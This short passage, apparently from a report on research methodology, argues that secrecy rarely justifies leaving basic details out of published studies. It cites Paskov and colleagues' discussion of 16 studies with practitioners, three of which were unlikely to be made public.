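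Secrecy is a weak reason for omitting most of these details. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with practitioners, and three of those studies were unlikely ever to be made public, for security or commercial reasons. Publishing the tasks from such a study might help an attacker, but publishing the number of participants, the tools the comparison group had or the width of an uncertainty interval would not.
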